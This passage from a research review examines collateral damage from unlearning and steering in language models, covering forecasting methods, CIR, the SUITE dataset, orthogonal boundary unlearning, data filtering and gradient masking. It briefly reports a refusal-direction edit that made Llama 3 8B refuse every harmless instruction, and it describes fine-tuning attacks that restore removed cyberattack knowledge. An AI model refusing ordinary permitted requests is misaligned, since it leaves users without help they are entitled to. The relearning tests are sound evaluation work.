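Neurologists face a similar problem, because the location of a lesion on a brain scan only partly predicts the patient's deficits. *Using causal methods to map symptoms to brain circuits in neurodevelopment disorders* notes that injuries to different regions can cause similar symptoms, and that an injury to one region can cause a variety of unrelated symptoms. Damage to "hubs", areas connected to much of the brain, can produce more widespread deficits than damage to specialised networks.

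Lesion network mapping tries to improve on using a lesion's location alone by also considering the brain areas connected to it. Researchers mark each patient's lesion on a standard brain. They then use scans of about 1,000 healthy people to map the other areas whose activity rises and falls with activity at that spot. Averaging these maps over patients with the same symptom is supposed to reveal the network behind the symptom. More than 200 papers have used the method since 2015.

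Van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) challenged it in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*. They showed that the basic procedure amounts to

map = sum of the rows of M × C

where C is a table of how strongly each pair of brain regions is connected in healthy people, and M records where the patients' lesions are. Each lesion just picks out a row of C. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, their sum approaches the sum of all the rows, whatever the patients' symptoms were.

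Some published maps look suspiciously alike. Those for addiction, migraine, stuttering after brain injury and a disturbed sense of agency correlated with one another at 0.62 to 0.89. For several conditions, moving the lesions to random places produced maps that correlated with the originals at 0.73 to 0.95. These are striking examples, and the average absolute correlation across 102 published maps was only 0.40, which leaves room for real differences between conditions.

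In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, Voyles Askham (2026) reports that two of the method's defenders, Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox of Harvard, already check whether each map is specific to its condition, and that they reanalysed their data and found that the maps were specific. One way to test for specificity is to compare patients with and without a deficit, as *Lesion Network Mapping of Acute Neurological Deficits and Its Prognostic Value* did for seven kinds of deficit in 565 stroke patients. Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can solve a problem built into the mathematics. František Váša of King's College London takes a position between the two sides, but also points to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke. For forecasting, that failure matters more than the dispute about the maps, because a map can be specific to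 a condition without predicting much about what a new patient will lose.

The criticism suggests a check on forecasts for language models, because a forecaster can look successful by predicting damage to the same abilities every time if some abilities are fragile whatever a developer removes. Ong and colleagues tested for this by subtracting each behaviour's average change from the measured effects. Across all 67 behaviours, the rank correlation fell only from 0.22 to 0.19 in Gemma 3 4B and from 0.27 to 0.26 in Qwen, so their forecaster captures something specific to the steering direction.

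It is less clear whether the unlearning forecaster would pass. Su and colleagues left out forget sets from one subject area at a time, but the regressions' training data may have included the same test texts paired with other forget sets. Part of the regressions' success could therefore come from learning which texts are easily damaged. Comparing the forecasts with each text's average damage across the other forget sets would show whether it does.

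### How far the forecasts extend

The largest model in any of these forecasting studies had 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models. The unlearning forecasts cover gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL, but not RMU, which works on activations and could spread damage differently.

Su and colleagues' forecasts also cover only one kind of damage, changes in perplexity on Wikipedia passages. A small predicted change doesn't guarantee that a model will answer questions correctly, or that it will refuse, hedge or bet as it did before.

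Ong and colleagues forecast dispositions, but they rely on another language model's scores. When one of the researchers rated responses for 15 important behaviours, those ratings agreed with the model's closely enough to meet the study's own standard on only four. The researchers also steered the models gently enough to keep the text coherent. Deleting a direction altogether may be a larger change, so a forecast fitted to small changes might not hold for it.

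Effects that differ between models are especially hard to predict. For example, after refusal was removed, average stated confidence rose in Qwen3 30B and fell slightly in Gemma 4 26B, so a rule learned from either model would have been wrong about the other. The unlearning forecaster's features depend only on the texts and would be identical for both models, so a developer would have to train the forecaster separately on each one.

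The steering forecaster uses the model's own activations, so it could in principle predict that confidence will rise in one model and fall in the other. Using activations is probably the right approach, because the written definitions of the behaviours barely predicted side effects, with rank correlations of 0.07 to 0.10. But nobody has tried to predict those shifts in confidence, and the forecaster gets the direction wrong in 22–32% of its boldest predictions.

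When steering a small model, it is often easier to measure the side effects than to predict them. Ong and colleagues measured all the side effects in roughly 200 hours per model on a single graphics processor, or about three or four hours for each behaviour they steered. A forecast would save far more when a developer wants to make a very large model unlearn something, because every failed attempt is expensive, but these studies provide no evidence that the forecasts work there.

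## Whether the damage can be avoided

The pessimistic view is that damage is inherent in removal, because a model's abilities share parts. It has three premises:

1. The target uses some of the same directions and weights as other abilities.
2. Nobody can remove the target without changing those shared parts.
3. Changing the shared parts makes the other abilities worse.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* comes close to this view of finished models, which it describes as poorly organised for surgical removal. The optimistic view blames blunt tools instead:

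1. The target also uses some parts that other abilities don't need.
2. Changing only those parts is enough to remove the target.
3. Current methods change the shared parts too, because of how they compute their updates or choose their training examples.

People on both sides agree that abilities overlap, so showing overlap doesn't settle the question. They disagree about whether a developer can remove the target by changing only the parts of the model that no other ability uses. Testing this requires measuring forgetting of the target and damage to other abilities together.

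### Narrower updates

When a model learns or unlearns a sentence, the update to a weight matrix comes from two lists of numbers for each token. One is the activation a that enters the layer, and the other is the gradient g, which describes how the layer's output should change. If another fact has the activation a′ and the gradient g′, the overlap between the two updates is

(a·a′)(g·g′)

Two facts can interfere just because their sentences have a similar form. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found a similarity of 84% between the updates for forgetting the capitals of France and Spain. The similarity was 8% for an unrelated fact, that diamond contains carbon. These figures don't measure how much knowledge the model lost.

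CIR removes the shared part before computing the update:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the activations and gradients at each feed-forward layer.
2. Find their average and the directions along which they vary most. These are common to many of the texts, so they are probably not specific to any one fact.
3. Delete about 24 of these directions from the activations and 36 from the gradients.
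4. Compute the update from what is left, and find the directions again after each pass through the forget set.

For example, suppose two facts have the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), and the first entry represents something common to both. Their cosine similarity is 100 ÷ 101, or 0.99. Deleting the first entry leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. The deletion affects only the calculation of the update, so the model still uses the common directions.

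Sondej and Yang tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about cyberattacks from WMDP. They stopped each run once general performance had worsened by 0.5%, then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on related facts. With an existing method called circuit breakers, which changes the activations on hazardous text, the model still answered 57.2% of the questions correctly afterwards. Adding CIR lowered this to 43.7%, and adding a new loss function as well lowered it to 37.4%. These figures are for the layers where CIR worked best, but adding it helped in all five ranges of layers, by 3.6 to 13.5 points. Since the limit on damage was the same throughout, the comparison is good evidence that the older method did more damage than was needed to remove the same knowledge.

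The paper's headline claim, that CIR disrupts general performance 30 times less than other methods, is less informative because the factor of 30 is the ratio between the limits at which the researchers stopped each method. They stopped CIR when loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let the other methods continue to 3% because none of them had lowered accuracy by more than a point within the 0.1% limit.

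They also found that damage was a sign of superficial forgetting. In 50 unlearning runs, whatever the model forgot before its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% stayed forgotten after fine-tuning, while later forgetting was usually reversible. They attribute this to the later updates breaking general representations, which an attacker's training texts can easily repair. On the pessimistic view, by contrast, the most thorough removals should do the most damage.

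CIR has been tried on only a few hundred facts, and measuring damage by average loss on Wikipedia text could miss harm to a related subject. CIR is also a poor fit for dispositions because it assumes that common representations are irrelevant to the target. Sondej and Yang point out that the representations behind a tendency such as deceptiveness may occur in all sorts of texts.

### Better examples of what to keep

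Much of the damage may come from the training examples. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called SUITE around four topics, including the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, a model has to forget 25 facts and keep everything else. The questions about what it should keep include some on the same subject as the forgotten facts (when did *Challenger* first fly?), some with the same form (how many seconds did Usain Bolt take to run 100 metres?) and some that share a word with them (how deep is the Challenger Deep?).

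They trained Llama 3.2 3B to forget the disaster with SUITE, and also with a simpler dataset of only direct questions about the disaster and retain questions on related topics. In the table, "known" is the percentage of the 25 facts that the model gave in answer to at least one question, and "kept" is its accuracy on the retain questions. The original model scored 100% on "known" and 51.1% on "kept".

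| Method | Known, simple data | Kept, simple data | Known, SUITE | Kept, SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 16 | 23.8 | 4 | 45.2 |
| NPO | 96 | 40.8 | 12 | 39.8 |
| PDU | 92 | 39.5 | 36 | 46.8 |
| RMU | 100 | 46.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| JensUn | 12 | 45.7 | 0 | 49.1 |
| JensUn++ | 4 | 47.1 | 0 | 50.5 |

With GradDiff, better data nearly doubled the model's accuracy on retained questions and also made it forget more. The model and method were the same in both cases, so most of the original damage was avoidable. Retention and forgetting both need to be measured, because a model trained with RMU kept nearly everything it was meant to keep, but the right question could still draw out every fact it was meant to remove.

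Peleg and colleagues' own method, JensUn++, trains the model to politely refuse questions about the topic to be forgotten, even when part of the answer is already written, and to match the original model's probabilities on retained questions. It rescales the forgetting term during training so that neither aim dominates. It also pairs each retained question with a question of the same format about the topic to be forgotten, which pushes the model to rely on content instead of wording.

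Unlearning all four topics one after another with JensUn++ cut the share of facts Llama knew about them from 95% to 3%. Its accuracy on retained questions fell only from 53.2% to 51.6%, and its MMLU score from 58.0% to 57.8%. The largest loss was on the questions closest to the target, where accuracy fell from 44.0% to 38.7%. The other four methods in the comparison left accuracy on these questions between 17.3% and 30.7%. In a second model, Ministral 3B, JensUn++ lowered accuracy on the closest questions from 38.7% to 29.3%.

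These results support the optimistic view for small, well-defined sets of facts. But a model that has learned to refuse may still have the knowledge, and the reported relearning test retrained it only on harmless questions from the retain set. SUITE also tests topics chosen in advance, whereas Ko and colleagues' automated search kept finding new holes after each repair.

### Better answers for the forget set

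Another possible source of damage is the answer a method teaches in place of the original. Dolgova and Stich argue that random labels do harm because they contradict what the model should believe about similar examples. Their remedy, local teacher distillation, estimates how a retrained model would respond:

1. Find the retained examples that the model represents most similarly to the forget set.
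2. Train a small separate network, the teacher, on those examples alone.
3. Have the teacher classify the forget set, and record the probabilities it gives to its top three categories.
4. Train the original model to match those probabilities on the forget set, while also training it on the correct labels for the retained data.

They tried this on the network that had to forget half of its training photos of couches. The goal was to match the retrained network, so a score can be too low as well as too high.

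| Photographs | Retrained | Random labels | Local teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couches to forget | 47.4% | 73.2% | 53.4% |
| Couches to keep | 99.7% | 88.2% | 97.4% |
| New couches | 49.6% | 50.2% | 43.0% |
| All new photos | 72.1% | 67.9% | 70.8% |

The teacher brought the network closer to the retrained one on both forgetting and retention, although random labels did better on new couches. Choosing similar examples was essential. When the teacher was trained on randomly chosen photos instead, accuracy on the couches to forget dropped to 20.0%, far below the retrained network's. The procedure took about a seventh as long as retraining. It has only been tested on image classifiers, and a language model's forget set would usually be more varied than photos of couches.

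### The harder case of dual-use knowledge

Isolated facts are an easy test for the optimistic view. Knowledge of cyberattacks is harder to separate, because people who defend computer systems use much of it too. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to protect the harmless side explicitly. The method collects a model's activations on harmless questions that closely resemble dangerous ones, and finds the directions V that account for 95% of their squared length. It then replaces any weight update ΔW with

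ΔW(I − VVᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves an activation as it is. If an activation lies entirely within the protected directions, the bracket turns it into zero, so the update has no effect on it. In the late attention layers that Ronchetti edited, the protected directions took up only 8% of the dimensions on average, which seems to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

The table shows the version that trains the model by gradient ascent on hacking texts. "Dangerous requests answered" is the share of dangerous dual-use questions that the model didn't refuse.

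| Model | WMDP cyber questions | MMLU | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 22.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 30.6% → 23.3% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 98.8% → 99.6% |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 78.0% → 66.9% |

The first three models kept both their general ability and the hazardous knowledge. Qwen's disposition changed. It refused far more dangerous requests, although nobody had trained it to refuse. SmolLM had almost never refused before, and still almost never did. The models still answered nearly all the harmless questions, but Ronchetti checked only whether they answered, not whether their answers were right.

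Granite lost general knowledge along with hazardous knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on either test. Granite lost about 77% of its score above that level on the cyber questions and 73% on MMLU, so the removal was hardly selective. Protecting 99% of the squared length instead of 95% roughly halved both losses, to 5.1 and 9.1 points, so it reduced the damage mostly by removing less of the hazardous knowledge.

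This is the best evidence here for the pessimistic view, but it isn't conclusive. The protected directions came from harmless dual-use questions, while MMLU covers 57 subjects, so the damage may have occurred along directions the method didn't protect. Still, none of these selective methods has removed a whole dual-use field from a finished model without damaging neighbouring fields.

### Keeping the knowledge separate from the start

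How much abilities overlap depends partly on training. In Wybitul and colleagues' experiment, unlearning biology usually did less damage to models that had been trained to keep it separate. A developer who knows in advance what to remove can also prevent the model from learning it, or confine it to a part of the model that is easy to delete.

Data filtering takes the first approach. O'Brien and colleagues filtered whole documents, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* filters single words and phrases. A classifier marks the tokens that concern medicine, and the model is not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, a placeholder also replaces them in the text. When both methods reduced the model's medical ability by the same amount, filtering tokens harmed its ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

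The largest models in that study had 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, they scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, with no visible loss in other sciences or the humanities. The removal was also durable, since a model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much medical text to regain its knowledge as one treated with RMU.

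Filtering depends on finding the relevant text, and it always misses some. Selective Gradient Masking is designed to tolerate such mistakes. Shilov and colleagues use it to reserve a few weights for biology during training. Once labelled examples have taught those weights some biology, unlabelled biology text mostly updates them too. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

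In one experiment, researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Even when the labels missed a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens), the model kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 965,000 tokens. The share that leaked was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

The next table shows how much removing biology damaged the Wikipedia model. A figure of 38% means ordinary training would have reached the same loss with 38% less computation. A negative figure means the model did better than an ordinary one.

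| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Culture, geography, history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology, but it harmed neighbouring subjects far more than filtering out only the biology articles did. Some of that extra harm is probably unavoidable, because medical articles contain biology that the simple filter leaves in. But the reserved weights may also have stored some medical knowledge that was deleted with them, which would be collateral damage.

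*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the same idea to dispositions. The method directs unwanted behaviour learned during reinforcement learning into small add-on networks, which the developer can then delete. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in ordinary fine-tuning. Like masking during pretraining, the method requires the developer to anticipate the behaviour, so it can't help with behaviour the model already has.

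### Side effects that help

A removal can also improve a model, as *Beyond Forgetting* showed in an experiment with a truthfulness direction. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B.

| Direction | WMDP | MMLU | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.7% | 59.6% | 42.6% |
| Random | 25.5% | 53.6% | 42.9% |
| Truthfulness | 25.0% | 53.0% | 49.9% |

The two directions removed about the same amount of hazardous knowledge and lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, but only the truthfulness direction made the model more accurate on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Training pushed the activations only on hazardous texts, and TruthfulQA covers other topics, so the benefit seems to come from the same lack of precision that causes collateral damage.

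A refusal direction had a much worse side effect. When the researchers used it on Llama 3 8B, the share of harmless instructions the model refused rose from 3.8% to 100%, while its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%.

Some apparent gains come only from making an existing skill easier to use. Applying a direction for worked examples raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 10.1% to 47.2%. But the original model could already solve 81.8% of them when its prompt included five worked examples. The change also lowered the model's MMLU score by 13 points.

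Filtering medical tokens also helped models learn to refuse health questions. After refusal training, models that had seen placeholders instead of medical words refused these questions twice as often as unfiltered models, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This was unexpected, because a model might be expected to need medical knowledge to recognise the questions it should refuse. The researchers suggest that the filtered models only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is an easy task.

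### Losses that no method can spare

Some losses are unavoidable because they follow from what was removed. A model that has forgotten that *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff must also fail a question about how long after liftoff "the disaster of January 1986" happened.

Removing a subject also removes whatever it contributed to the model's knowledge of related subjects. When Shilov and colleagues left the biology articles out of the training data, the model also lost some knowledge of medicine. They expect this loss to be larger with a perfect filter, because it would also remove the biology in other articles.

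Removing a broader target causes broader losses. The models trained without medical tokens could still tell medical text from other text, but they had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted to block only questions about infectious disease would have to define the target more narrowly and accept that some of the general medical knowledge left in the model might help a user work out what was removed.

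A developer can still choose who bears these losses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that confining dangerous knowledge to removable weights can produce two models, one with the knowledge and one without. The developer could release the model without it to everyone and give the other to trusted users such as vaccine researchers.
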